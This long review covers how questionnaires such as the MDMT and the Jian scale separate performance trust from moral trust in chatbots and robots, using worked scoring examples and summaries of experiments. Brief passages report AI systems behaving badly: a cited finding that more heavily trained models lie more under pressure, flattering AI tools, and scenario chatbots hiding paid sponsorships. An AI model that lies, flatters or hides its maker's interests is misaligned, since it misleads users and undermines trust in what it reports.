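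According to the review, however, the participants did think that AI can have good intentions. This supports both the psychologists' claim that moral trust in AI is real as a state of mind and the sceptics' warning that people credit AI with capacities it lacks. Everett and colleagues themselves say that calling AI trustworthy may affect whom people hold responsible.

Malle, the psychologist who helped build the MDMT, took a similar position in a 2025 talk, *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?* He asked whether it makes sense to treat LLMs as agents that have trustworthiness, and answered that the critical question is whether people treat them that way. Whether they do could depend on how a model communicates, who owns it and what purpose it serves, all of which researchers can vary in experiments.

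Malle reported that about 70% of people consider robots and AI suitable targets for blame. About 20% decline to judge robots on moral trustworthiness, an option the MDMT offers through the answer "Does Not Fit", and they do so more often when a robot is simple or looks simple. A minority of the public thus seems to share the sceptics' view, at least about basic machines. A questionnaire can measure how much moral trust everyone else has, but if the sceptics are right, a high score only shows how firmly people hold a mistaken expectation.

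### What a chatbot would need to deserve it

Malle also asked which moral attributes we would want an LLM to have, and what it would take to build one that really had them. He answered the first question with the three moral dimensions of the MDMT, possibly along with virtues such as patience and modesty.

Building ethics, transparency and benevolence into a model would be harder. To be ethical, it would need what Malle calls norm competence. It would have to represent norms that vary in strength and differ between communities and situations, and update them from continuing feedback. To be transparent, it would have to monitor itself, explain itself and tell the truth. To be benevolent, it would need social manners, empathy and the ability to take other people's perspectives. Malle's slide has only "LLMs???" under this list. In his own project, human teachers instead correct a behaviour tree,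 an explicit structure that determines which action a machine takes in which circumstances. A teacher can see a norm in such a tree and change it, which is much harder to do in an LLM.

Sceptics could accept nearly everything on the list. Researchers can test whether a model follows local norms or tells the truth under pressure, and developers can train it to do better. The old disagreement returns over empathy, because a model might respond to distress exactly as a kind person would and feel nothing. Baier would not call that benevolence, though anyone who thinks stable dispositions are enough would.

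Even a chatbot that met all of these requirements might not be one that people should simply trust. In *Keep Trusting*, Zanotti, Petrolo and Chiffi (2023) defended the notion of trustworthy AI because it captures ethical matters, such as fairness, that reliability alone leaves out. Zanotti's 2025 paper takes its title from its thesis that AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted. If trusting means to stop questioning, as Nguyen says, we can demand that a chatbot meet high standards of accuracy and honesty and still check its answers. Without that definition the thesis seems odd, because there seems to be no point in deserving trust that nobody should give.

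Pritchard gives a reason to keep checking chatbots' answers that doesn't depend on goodwill. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but no sensible person would trust it, because it could so easily fail. He thinks chatbots are similar because, although they are usually right, they are indifferent to the truth and so could easily produce a falsehood at any point. The comparison is weaker if errors are mostly confined to certain kinds of question, such as requests for obscure references, because answers on well-documented subjects might then be safe enough.

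Pritchard advises people to use chatbots together with independent evidence, so that a belief never rests on a chatbot's answer alone. For the man on warfarin, that means calling the pharmacy before he takes the ibuprofen.

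## How questionnaires score the two kinds of trust

Researchers can measure people's moral trust in a chatbot only by asking them about it, and the result depends heavily on the questions. The MDMT is the questionnaire most deliberately designed to separate performance trust from moral trust, so it is a useful standard for judging the others.

### How Malle and Ullman built the MDMT

Malle and Ullman started from the idea that there are two kinds of trust. Capacity trust is trusting an agent to be capable of completing a task, and personal trust is trusting it not to put you at risk. They collected 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled", "reliable" and "honest", from research papers and a thesaurus. In a study published in 2018, participants placed each word on a scale between the two kinds of trust. The researchers then looked for groups of words that people had rated alike. They expected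 two groups but found four, which they named capable, reliable, ethical and sincere.

The next study checked whether other people would recognise these groups. Participants sorted 32 trust words and five unrelated ones into bins marked Reliable, Capable, Sincere, Ethical and Other. Between 51% and 88% of participants agreed on where to put the best words for each bin, more than the roughly 20% expected from random sorting, but the researchers had supplied the labels.

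The 16-item version followed in 2019, with four words for each dimension. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (Korpan, 2024) reports that the researchers kept the three best words for each dimension from the sorting study and added a fourth that seemed to fit. The items include "predictable" and "someone you can count on" for reliability, "skilled" and "meticulous" for capability, "principled" and "has integrity" for ethics, and "candid" and "genuine" for sincerity.

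None of the 16 words concerns kindness. Ullman addressed this in his dissertation, *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2021), with the sorting study in which 92 people grouped 41 words as they liked. The words now included phrases such as "looks out for others". He counted how often people put each pair of words together, and four statistical methods all supported five groups. People agreed less about what to call the groups. The most popular name, "moral", came from 30 of the 92 people, and "caring" came from 21, although many others chose near-synonyms.

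The current version of the questionnaire has 20 items, four for each of the five dimensions. The sorting study shows that people can tell these dimensions apart when they think about words, but not that they do so when they judge a particular chatbot.

### From ratings to scores

Participants rate how well each word describes a system, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). Ullman and Malle advise researchers to mix words from different dimensions so that participants don't see four words with similar meanings in a row.

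Each word also has a "Does Not Fit" option, which researchers treat as a missing answer, not as a zero. Someone who gives a chatbot 0 for "principled" thinks it has no principles, while someone who chooses "Does Not Fit" may think, like many of the philosophical sceptics, that a chatbot isn't the kind of thing that can have or lack principles.

In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) gave participants two "not applicable" options of their own design. Participants marked several items, including "This robot is principled", as not applicable to robots in general, and how often they did so changed with the scenario. Overall scores stayed about the same when participants had to answer every item, which is reassuring for comparing averages. But people with no opinion still had to pick a number, so the forced ratings may not have meant much. The study also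 predates ChatGPT, and people may choose "not applicable" less often when a machine can hold a conversation.

Suppose the man on warfarin fills in the 20-item version about his chatbot.

| Dimension | His ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 5, 4, 5, 6 | 5.00 |
| Competent | 6, 6, 5, 5 | 5.50 |
| Ethical | 3, 4, 3, Does Not Fit | 3.33 |
| Transparent | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3.00 |
| Benevolent | Does Not Fit for all four | None |

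His eight performance ratings add up to 42, so his performance trust is 42 ÷ 8 = 5.25. His seven moral ratings add up to 22, so his moral trust is 22 ÷ 7 = 3.14. The 2019 manual uses this method of averaging items. Averaging the ethical and transparent subscale scores instead would give 3.17, because the three ethical ratings would then count as much as the four transparent ones.

The missing answers matter much more than the gap between 3.14 and 3.17. He declined to rate five of the 12 moral words and none of the performance words, and neither moral score covers benevolence. Suppose his wife gives the same ratings but thinks a chatbot could be kind and this one isn't. She gives it 1 on all four benevolence words, so her moral score is 26 ÷ 11 = 2.36. She seems to trust the chatbot's morals much less than he does, but the whole difference comes from words he didn't rate.

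If older people chose "Does Not Fit" more often than younger people, the two groups' averages would also be based on different words. A moral trust score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how many people declined to rate each dimension.

### Checking that the items belong together

Averaging several items into one score makes sense only if they measure the same thing. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items of a scale agree (internal consistency). If people who rate a chatbot high on "reliable" also tend to rate it high on "consistent" and "predictable", alpha will be close to 1. Researchers generally regard values above 0.7 or 0.8 as good enough. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), Ullman and Malle report alphas of 0.92 for both performance subscales, 0.81 for the ethical one and 0.79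 for the sincere one.

Alpha has a weakness that matters for longer questionnaires. In its simplest form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, it is

alpha = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Alpha rises with the number of items, even if the average correlation between them stays the same. At an average correlation of 0.5, four items give an alpha of 0.80 and twelve give 0.92. A long scale can therefore have a high alpha even if it contains two separate groups of items.

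Researchers use factor analysis to find such groups. The method identifies a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations between all the items. Each item gets a loading on each factor, which shows how closely answers to the item follow that factor. Researchers can derive the groups from the data, in an exploratory analysis, or choose them beforehand and test how well they reproduce the correlations, in a confirmatory analysis. Either way, the analysis can only group items that someone included in the questionnaire, and the researchers have to decide what each factor means.

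In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) began a new Chinese scale with 14 items, including two about integrity, defined as truthfulness and not deceiving people. In an exploratory analysis of 455 people's answers, the three competence items loaded on one factor at between 0.62 and 0.73. The integrity items didn't form their own factor but loaded mainly on the competence factor, at 0.59 and 0.42, so people who thought the tools were capable tended to think they were honest too.

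Lai and colleagues removed both integrity items and two of the three benevolence items, which had shown the same overlap. That left a tidier scale of ten items, none about whether the tools tell the truth. The overlap was informative about how the public judges AI, but the final scale cannot be used to test whether it holds for other people or other chatbots.

Outsiders can judge such decisions only if researchers publish them. The HRI Scale Database reviews questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction against 13 guidelines. Its *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) rates the 16-item version as meeting 62% of them and the 20-item version as meeting only 23%. The 20-item version scored lower mainly because much of the detail is in Ullman's dissertation and not in the paper reviewed, so its rating reflects incomplete reporting more than a bad questionnaire. The reviewers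 didn't credit either paper with testing validity, which is whether the scale measures what it is supposed to measure.

### One score for both kinds of trust

Most researchers who study people's trust in AI use a different questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. People rate its 12 statements from 1 to 7. Some statements concern performance ("The system is reliable"), some concern morals ("The system has integrity", "The system is deceptive"), and some are general ("I am confident in the system"). Researchers usually reverse the ratings of the five negative statements and average all 12 into one score.

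That score falls when a system is bad at its job and also when it is dishonest. McGrath, Lack and colleagues showed this in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), using short stories about an AI assistant that recommends phone plans. The average trust score was 3.38 when the assistant recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data, and 5.03 when it recommended a good one. The average was 2.83 when the assistant put companies that had paid for the position at the top of its list without telling the customer, and 5.09 when it ignored sponsorship. A researcher who saw only a score of about 3 couldn't tell whether people thought the assistant was incompetent or dishonest.

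McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version for experiments that measure trust repeatedly. People rate how far they feel confident in the assistant, find it reliable and think they can trust it. The researchers note that none of the three items is about integrity and suggest that performance matters most when people decide whether to trust AI. This seems too strong. They chose the items partly because these agreed best with the other statements and with people's intention to follow the assistant's advice, and only the reliability item is plainly about performance. People also gave the assistant that hid its sponsorship lower ratings on the short version. Words like "trust" and "confident" are broad enough that dishonesty can lower the ratings, but the ratings don't show whether dishonesty was the cause.

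Another problem with the single score is that it treats distrust as the opposite of trust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed 1,485 people in the United States videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car. Each person saw one behave well and the other badly. The bad chatbot got basic facts wrong, such as claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Confirmatory factor analysis favoured separate factors for the questionnaire's seven positive and five negative statements. The two-factor version scored 0.952 on an index of fit where researchers hope for at least 0.95, while the one-factor version scored 0.887. The two-factor version still did not fit very well, because it missed the target on another index.

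Separate scores for trust and distrust can distinguish people who would all appear moderately trusting on a single scale. Suppose a woman who has never used a chatbot answers "not at all" to all 12 statements because she has no reason to trust or distrust it. After the negative items are reversed, her average is 3.5, close to the middle of the scale. A regular user who has learned to trust a chatbot with poems but not with references might rate every statement 5, for an average of 4.17.

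The finding may simply reflect how the questions were worded. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people can respond differently to negatively worded questions, which can create a separate factor by itself. They still think the distinction between trust and distrust is justified, because it has support in theory and because the two were related to people's emotions in different ways.

In this scale, distrust also overlaps with moral judgement. Four of the five negative statements concern deceit, suspicion or harm, while several of the positive ones concern dependability, so the two factors might partly separate values from competence. Wording or general approval seems to have mattered more, though, because "The system has integrity" was grouped with the positive statements. The video results also suggest this. The researchers varied only whether the chatbot's answers were correct,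 and the average distrust score was 4.81 for the chatbot that got facts wrong and 2.31 for the one that got them right.

### Scales made for generative AI

Newer questionnaires focus more on conversation and relationships, but they differ in where they place honesty. Lai and colleagues list eight recent measures of trust in AI, and only Huynh and Aichner's has integrity as a named dimension.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Human-AI Trust Scale, which was developed with people in China and the United States and does include moral items. Its 22 items, selected from 72 candidates, form four factors: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Many of the benevolence and integrity items come from questionnaires about friends and colleagues, although the factor's name suggests moral trust. One item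 is about whether people could confide in AI and know that "he/she would not discuss my concerns with others", and another is about whether AI would think their worries were silly. These items concern discretion and respect. The plainest item about honesty, "The AI is deceptive", belongs to perceived risk, so anyone who measured moral trust using only the benevolence and integrity score would miss it.

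An 11-item scale by Choung and colleagues gives one score for "human-like" trust, which combines benevolence and integrity, and another for trust in how well the system functions. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) kept benevolence and integrity together because their correlation was 0.966. In the study by Lai and colleagues, integrity was instead grouped with competence. The choice of items may explain part of this difference, because Choung and colleagues' integrity dimension also covers reliability, which is performance trust in the MDMT.

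Some scales barely separate trust in an AI's competence from trust in its values. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025), people rate statements such as "I tend to trust more LLMs over other people", which someone could agree with because they trust LLMs' competence or because they trust their values.

The scale by Lai and colleagues can also count distrust as trust. Three of its ten items ask whether people would trust AI tools more if the tools explained how they work, explained their outputs or gave sources. A sceptic might agree strongly with all three because she doesn't trust the tools now. Her agreement would raise her overall score, which is the average of three subscales, each scored from 1 to 5. If she scored 2 for competence, 1 for warmth and 5 for transparency, her overall score would be 2.67. Someone who scored 3, 2 and 3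 would get the same overall score, despite having more confidence in the tools' competence and warmth. Lai and colleagues' own data suggest that this problem is real. When they analysed the three subscales together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes.

### What a single question can show

Polling companies seldom have room for 20 items about one subject, so they tend to ask a single question, such as "How much do you trust AI?" Malle and Ullman accept that one item may be enough to measure a general feeling of trust. A company that repeats the question every year can see whether that feeling is growing, and with a large sample it can compare men with women or young people with old.

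A single question is more informative if it specifies what people are trusting AI to do. KFF's question about "reliable health information" measured performance trust on one subject. A pollster could also measure one part of moral trust with one question, such as whether people trust a chatbot to tell them when its maker profits from a recommendation.

When a question asks only whether people trust AI, they have to decide for themselves what it means. Lai and colleagues interviewed 68 students and teachers at a Chinese high school. One participant trusted AI for practical help with work but not for news, and so had no single answer. Another distrusted generative AI in general because companies had trained it on artists' work without permission. A poll would count this person as distrustful, but the answer would not show whether they thought the tools were accurate.

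Asking only a general question about trust limits what a poll can show about differences between groups. If women in some country thought chatbots were competent but didn't believe they were honest, and men thought the reverse, both groups might give the same average answer, and the poll would show no difference. If women gave a lower answer, the poll wouldn't show whether they had more doubts about accuracy, honesty or the companies. It also wouldn't separate people who distrust AI from people who know little about it, unless it gave them a way to say so.

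Researchers also can't check internal consistency with a single question. If many people misread it, no other items can reveal the mistake. Scharowski and colleagues add that researchers often write such questions for one study and never use them again, which makes results hard to compare.

### Who chose the questions

Korpan objects that the people most exposed to harm from robots did not help write the trust scales. For some scales, researchers consulted specialists with years of experience in robotics, a field that has often excluded Black people, women and queer people. For others, they relied on undergraduates or paid online workers. In one validation study for the MDMT, 76.5% of participants described themselves as non-Hispanic white, and all participants read sentences about a robot instead of interacting with one.

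He proposes that members of an affected community should first say what would influence their trust. They would then use a robot, fill in a draft questionnaire, mark which questions were essential and explain in interviews what the questionnaire had missed. The researchers would revise it and repeat the process until the questions stopped changing.

In his position paper, Korpan doesn't report results from a scale made in this way, but he describes a study in which researchers used a card game to interview older adults about robot assistants. The older adults' concerns included privacy and control, and none of the 16 words in the first MDMT is about either. An older person who worried that a machine was recording her could rate it highly for skill and sincerity, but she would have no item on which to report that worry.

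His proposal would make groups harder to compare. If every community wrote its own questionnaire, a score of 4 in one would not mean the same as a score of 4 in another. Scores would be easier to compare if every community used a shared set of items and added its own.

The objection also applies to newer scales. In the main survey by Lai and colleagues, the average age was 29 and two thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The sample probably included very few older people who take several medicines, though a chatbot's mistake about drug interactions could seriously harm them.

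## Whether people's judgements keep the two apart

A questionnaire can give separate scores for performance trust and moral trust even if the people who fill it in don't judge the two separately. Someone who likes a chatbot may rate it highly on every trait, including both "skilled" and "honest". Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression, good or bad, affects people's ratings of particular traits.

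Researchers can test whether people separate the two kinds of trust by changing one thing about a machine and seeing which ratings change. Suppose the man on warfarin learns that a painkiller company pays his chatbot's maker. His rating for "honest" should fall. If his rating for "skilled" also falls, that may be a halo effect, or he may have reasoned, sensibly, that a chatbot biased towards the company's painkillers will give worse advice about painkillers. Most experiments can't easily distinguish these two explanations.

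### Robots that change for better or worse

In their 2019 experiment, Ullman and Malle analysed the answers of 759 people who had read about a robot working in an airport, a bar, a nuclear plant or an aeroplane. Participants rated the robot on the 16 words of the MDMT, read that its behaviour had changed, and rated it again. The airport robot, for example, chose suspicious travellers for pat-downs. In some versions, the number of times it completed this task out of 10 rose from 7 to 10 or fell from 7 to 4. In others, it began to disregard the airport's procedures or stopped giving the real reason for its choices.

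Ullman and Malle used principal components analysis, which resembles factor analysis, and found that the changes in people's ratings formed two components. All eight words for reliability and capability fell into one, which explained 35.2% of the variation, and all eight words for ethics and sincerity fell into the other, which explained 29.4%. This supports the distinction between performance trust and moral trust, but not the four dimensions that the questionnaire started from.

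This support is weaker than it looks, because ratings, including those for reliability, also changed when people read about changes in other qualities. Evidence about capability or sincerity also had almost no effect, accounting for at most 3% of the variation in any subscale, compared with 6% to 24% for evidence about reliability and 13% to 23% for evidence about ethics.

The stories may partly explain why participants did not fully separate the two kinds of trust. To make the robot seem less capable, Ullman and Malle wrote that it now acted only when a supervisor prompted it, which has little to do with its skill. And a security robot that disregards procedures is both breaking the rules and doing its job badly, so a participant could understand the story correctly and still rate the robot lower on both. Ullman and Malle describe their results as "partial support" for a multidimensional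 concept of trust.

Later studies with the MDMT had similar results. Malle and Ullman report that its subscales often correlate above 0.5 and that analyses usually yield only two factors. They suggest that people may have a more detailed idea of trust than they use when judging a particular robot or person.

Even if people's performance and moral scores were correlated at 0.5, about one person in three would be in the top half on one score and the bottom half on the other, assuming both scores followed a bell curve. Random errors in people's ratings make a correlation look weaker than it is. If the two scales had alphas of 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation without those errors would be about 0.59, which is still well short of 1. Some of the correlation may also arise because some people give generous ratings to everything, whatever they think of the machine.

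Ratings on the subscales can also diverge when the evidence is specific enough. In the final study of Ullman's dissertation, as Malle and Ullman describe it, people learned something new about a robot or a person, and their ratings on all five subscales changed in different ways. News about kindness changed benevolence ratings more than any other ratings, and more than news about reliability or sincerity changed them. So people may give a machine similar ratings on every dimension mainly when they have no specific reason to rate the dimensions differently.

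### Unfair, mean and selfish robots

Experiments with working robots have found both that people judge performance and morality separately and that one judgement affects the other, sometimes in the same study. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a robot called Nao supported players in a series of games, sometimes equally and sometimes not. Moral trust in Nao averaged 4.21 when it divided its help equally, 2.55 when it was unfair early in the game and 2.64 when it was unfair late. Performance trust was also higher when Nao was fair.

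That spillover might be reasonable, since Nao's job was to support the players and it neglected one of them. But performance trust also depended on who benefited. It averaged 5.00 when Nao had favoured the person giving the rating and 4.38 when it had favoured the other player. Nao was equally skilled in both cases, so self-interest seems to have affected how people judged its competence. Everett and colleagues cite a related finding, that people are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they gain from it.

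The same participants did treat the two kinds of question differently in one respect. They answered "NA", meaning that a word didn't apply to Nao, about eight times as often for moral words as for performance words.

Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, ran a much smaller experiment in which people played a guessing game with a small humanoid robot that described or mimed words for them. A correct guess could win them a chocolate. In the fourth of five stages, the robot became mean or started playing against its human teammate. Moral trust fell from its first-stage level by an amount that would arise by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. The change in performance trust would arise by chance about 7 times in 100, which is above the usual cut-off of 5.

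The experiment shows that people lose moral trust in a robot that turns against them, but it is too small to show that they go on trusting its abilities. Jelínek and Fischer had to discard 10 of their 24 participants because of technical problems, and with 14 people even a fairly large drop in performance trust can fail to reach statistical significance. They also didn't report a test of whether moral trust fell more than performance trust.

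A robot that plays against its teammate also makes the team do worse, so moral and performance failures occur together. Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021) designed a game to separate the two in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*. A person and a robot search for coloured targets. A gold target adds 100 points to the team's score and a red one subtracts 100. A pink one also subtracts 100 from the team's score but adds 100 to the robot's own. In one version the robot picks up red targets in some rounds, and in the other it picks up pink ones in the same rounds. The team loses the same number of points in both versions, so any difference in trust must come from the robot's apparent selfishness.

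Khavas and colleagues' paper presents a research plan without results, but it explains why they expected a difference. In research on how people judge each other, good behaviour counts for more than bad in judgements of competence, while the reverse is true for integrity. A brilliant translation shows that someone knows the language even if she has made mistakes before, whereas a theft shows that someone is willing to steal even if he has usually paid. If people judge machines in the same way, a chatbot could regain trust after a factual error by getting the next ten answers right, but ten honest answers would do little to restore trust after a lie.

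### Different machines, different kinds of trust

Performance trust and moral trust appear to be separate judgements, because which one matters more depends on the AI system. A preprint by Claessens and Everett, which Everett and colleagues cite, covered 20 systems. People's ratings of both performance and morality were related to their overall trust, but performance was the stronger indicator for systems such as Google Maps, and morality for systems such as autonomous killer drones.

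This is good evidence that people's answers contain two kinds of information, but weaker evidence that people give them different weight. If almost everyone thinks a route planner is morally harmless, their moral ratings will barely differ and so can't predict much.

Performance may matter less for trust in chatbots than for trust in some other machines. In a meta-analysis that Everett and colleagues also cite, a system's performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI, but predicted it better for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. This doesn't establish that moral judgements matter more for chatbots, since people may also trust a chatbot because it is familiar or pleasant to talk to.

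### Whether people expect a smarter machine to be a better one

Some researchers in AI safety defend the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. One of them, Armstrong, illustrated it by asking how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. If the public instead believes that more intelligent systems have better goals, news that a chatbot has become more capable could raise people's moral trust in it even though its values have not changed.

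In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett report nine experiments with nearly 4,000 people. In one, 695 people read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whom experts had found to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants rated the highly intelligent man and AI as more moral, and intelligence accounted for roughly 11% of the variation in those ratings. They also rated the highly moral man and AI as more intelligent, with morality accounting for 15% of the variation.

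A sceptic could say that this was to be expected, since being moral requires some understanding of moral rules and a more intelligent machine should understand them better. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence (understanding norms, predicting when an action would have bad outcomes and explaining why it was wrong) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). They also told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were.

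Intelligence had a very large effect on moral competence, accounting for about half of the variation in a sample of 353 people. It also accounted for 16% of the variation in moral motivation, although being better at achieving goals doesn't in itself make someone more motivated to act morally.

In another experiment, participants rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a scientific breakthrough made him or it far more intelligent. The table shows how much the ratings rose in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

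| Rating | Rise for the AI | Rise for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | 1.07 | 0.56 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.05 | 0.12 |

People became much more willing to call an AI trustworthy when they learned that it was more intelligent. When they learned the same about the man, his rating rose by 0.12, which could easily be chance. The trustworthiness rating came from a single question about trust in general, but in a later experiment, expected changes in trust followed expected changes in moral motivation more closely than expected changes in moral competence.

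People may simply have approved of the more intelligent machine and rated everything about it more highly, a halo effect. Myers and Everett reject this as a full explanation, partly because raising morality changed people's view of intelligence more than raising intelligence changed their view of morality, and because in several comparisons the effects were stronger for AI than for humans. This isn't decisive, because a halo effect can be stronger in one direction than the other. Someone's honesty may shape our general impression of them more than their cleverness does.

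Myers and Everett's results on danger make a better argument. When they asked 365 people directly what a leap in intelligence would change, respondents expected the AI to become more trustworthy, by 0.78 standard deviations, and also more dangerous, by 0.46. General approval should have made the AI seem safer, so people who expect it to become both better-meaning and more dangerous are not just rating it well on everything. However, the results on danger varied between experiments, and in the one with the breakthrough the AI seemed very slightly less dangerous afterwards.

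The experiments may overstate how much people infer about an AI's morality from its intelligence in everyday life. Participants knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except how intelligent it was, so they had little else to base a moral rating on. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has seen it flatter, refuse and backtrack, and might give less weight to its score on an intelligence test.

Inferring good values from intelligence doesn't always lead people to the wrong conclusion. Myers and Everett accept that more capable current AI systems tend to agree better with human moral judgements, and they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. People who make the inference may therefore be right for the wrong reason, and they will be wrong about a capable model whose developers skipped that training. A model that agrees with human moral judgements may also still be dishonest. In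 tests by Ren and colleagues, models trained with more computing power tended to lie more under pressure.

Research on people has also found spillover in the other direction, from moral judgements to judgements of competence. Myers and Everett cite experiments by Stellar and Willer in which participants judged people who had done something immoral to be less competent, even though the participants said that moral character should be irrelevant to job performance. If the same holds for chatbots, customers who learn that a company hid a sponsorship deal may start to doubt its chatbot's accuracy.

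### Personal and friendly chatbots

The experiments on intelligence used an imaginary AI that participants never spoke to. Lalot and Bertram came closer to ordinary use by showing people sample conversations with an invented chatbot called Conversea. Everett and colleagues cite this study as finding that a chatbot's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity form a single factor that influences trust.

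People may be able to tell these traits apart even when a single factor summarises their judgements. Pupils who do well in maths tend to do well in French, so a statistician could summarise their marks with one factor, even though the two subjects are different.

Lalot and Bertram's own results show some separation between the two. Kern (2025) explains in the university article *Conversing with chatbots* that some participants saw a personalised version of Conversea, which used people's names and referred to earlier conversations. They rated it as more benevolent and more competent than the impersonal version, but their ratings of its integrity and their overall trust were not significantly higher. Competence and integrity also mattered more for trust than benevolence did.

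These results don't fit the MDMT, which puts benevolence and honesty together under moral trust. Ratings of benevolence rose along with those of competence, but ratings of integrity did not clearly rise. This has a simple explanation that doesn't need a halo effect. Remembering what a customer said last week takes ability and is also something an attentive person does, so this one feature gave people a reason to rate the chatbot higher on both competence and benevolence, but no reason to think it tells the truth.

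A chatbot's friendly manner may affect what people do more than what they say about trust. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 132 students in Shanghai invested virtual coins in digital art on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi. Tobi wrote casually to some students, calling them "friend", and formally to others, calling them "master". Research assistants secretly wrote Tobi's messages from scripts. In each of seven rounds, students had 100 coins to invest, and the fourth and sixth investments always lost money.

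Students with the friendly Tobi invested an average of 76 coins in the first round and 82 in the second, while students with the servile Tobi invested 66 and 69. Tobi's manner accounted for about 5% of the variation in the first round and about 9% in the second. But the friendly Tobi didn't get higher trust ratings. After the first round, students rated their trust in it at 7.25 out of 10, against 7.55 for the servile version, a difference that could be due to chance. At the end, students rated Tobi on a nine-item scale that included "honest", "helpful" and "capable", and the averages were 3.67 out of 5 for the friendly version and 3.74 for the servile one.

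Trust did fall less after Tobi failed when it was friendly. After the first loss, ratings fell by 1.53 points for the friendly version and 2.58 for the servile one, although both had given equally bad advice. The paper also concludes that friendship helps trust to recover, but its data don't support this, since neither investments nor ratings recovered significantly faster with the friendly version.

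The nine-item scale combines both kinds of trust in one score, and its alpha was 0.90. Nine items reach that value when their average correlation is 0.5, so the students' ratings of Tobi's honesty, helpfulness and capability were probably correlated about as strongly as the subscales of the MDMT often are.

### When warmth fits the occasion

Zhang and Zhao tested whether a warm chatbot seems more moral than a businesslike one, as Dolan (2026) reports in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. They had 447 people in China chat with an AI for about six minutes about stress and how to cope with it. The AI was supportive and used emojis with some people, and was formal and efficient with others. The AI then gave advice on a moral dilemma, either accepting harm to one person for the sake of others or refusing to cause any harm.

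Tone alone made little difference. People didn't automatically see the warm chatbot as having more moral feeling, or the businesslike one as more capable of deliberate moral choice. The stakes mattered more. When no lives were at stake, people tended to see the warm chatbot as more caring and more trustworthy. When lives were at stake, they saw the businesslike chatbot as having more moral feeling and more capacity for moral choice, particularly if it recommended sacrificing one person to save several.

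People seem to have judged each chatbot by whether its manner suited the problem, since a simple halo effect from warmth would have helped the warm chatbot in both cases. They also took the businesslike chatbot's apparent skill as evidence of moral feeling, the same kind of spillover that Myers and Everett found. Dolan gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Zhang and Zhao asked about competence, benevolence and integrity, but Dolan reports only trustworthiness as a whole, so his account doesn't show whether warmth raised one of the three more than the others.

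A halo effect could also explain why flattering AI tools seemed both more intelligent and more moral in the preprint that Everett and colleagues cite. But users may instead have reasoned that a chatbot that agreed with them had the right answer and must therefore be intelligent. This reasoning is valid if the users were right, as they would assume.

### Advice about right and wrong

Agreement was also the strongest influence in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), a study of moral advice that included four experiments with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain considered two life-or-death dilemmas, including whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group in hiding. They gave their own opinion and then read advice from an expert or an AI, which either recommended the sacrifice for the greater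 good or rejected it because killing is wrong.

People trusted the AI less than the human, even when both gave the same advice. After Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, the standardised effect of having a human adviser was between 0.14 and 0.32, depending on the type of dilemma. Agreeing with the advice had a larger effect (0.48 to 0.58). People trusted advisers who rejected the sacrifice slightly more than those who recommended it (0.09), again controlling for agreement.

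Myers and Everett asked only how trustworthy the adviser was, so their results may not reflect moral trust alone, even though neither adviser had made a factual mistake. Performance trust and moral trust are hard to separate when the job is giving moral advice. An adviser on drug interactions can be competent and dishonest, but it is much less clear that an adviser on right and wrong could be good at the job and have bad values, because having good values is a large part of the job. A participant who thought that smothering the baby was monstrous could call the adviser immoral or incompetent and mean nearly the same thing.

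Another result suggests that some of the distrust of the AI was about its reliability. When people agreed with a human adviser, they tended to expect to agree with that adviser again on a different moral problem, but they were less inclined to expect this after agreeing with an AI. Doubting whether the AI would give good advice consistently is a matter of performance trust, even though the advice was about moral problems.

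## What interviews add, and a study of gender and trust in ChatGPT

A rating shows how much someone trusts a chatbot but seldom why. Researchers can guess at the reasons by looking at which ratings are correlated, or they can ask people in interviews.

### The reasons behind a rating

In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) had 27 young Swedes and Norwegians use My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, for four weeks. Participants answered open questions about it in writing three times during the study. One of them, whom the researchers call Benjamin, wrote, "I could make a banger carbonara from what it told me." Another, Fredrika, complained about adverts, writing, "It's shoving in my face that it's all about earning money." A single general question about trust would have hidden the difference between Benjamin's performance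 trust, at least for recipes, and Fredrika's concern about motives, which belong to moral trust.

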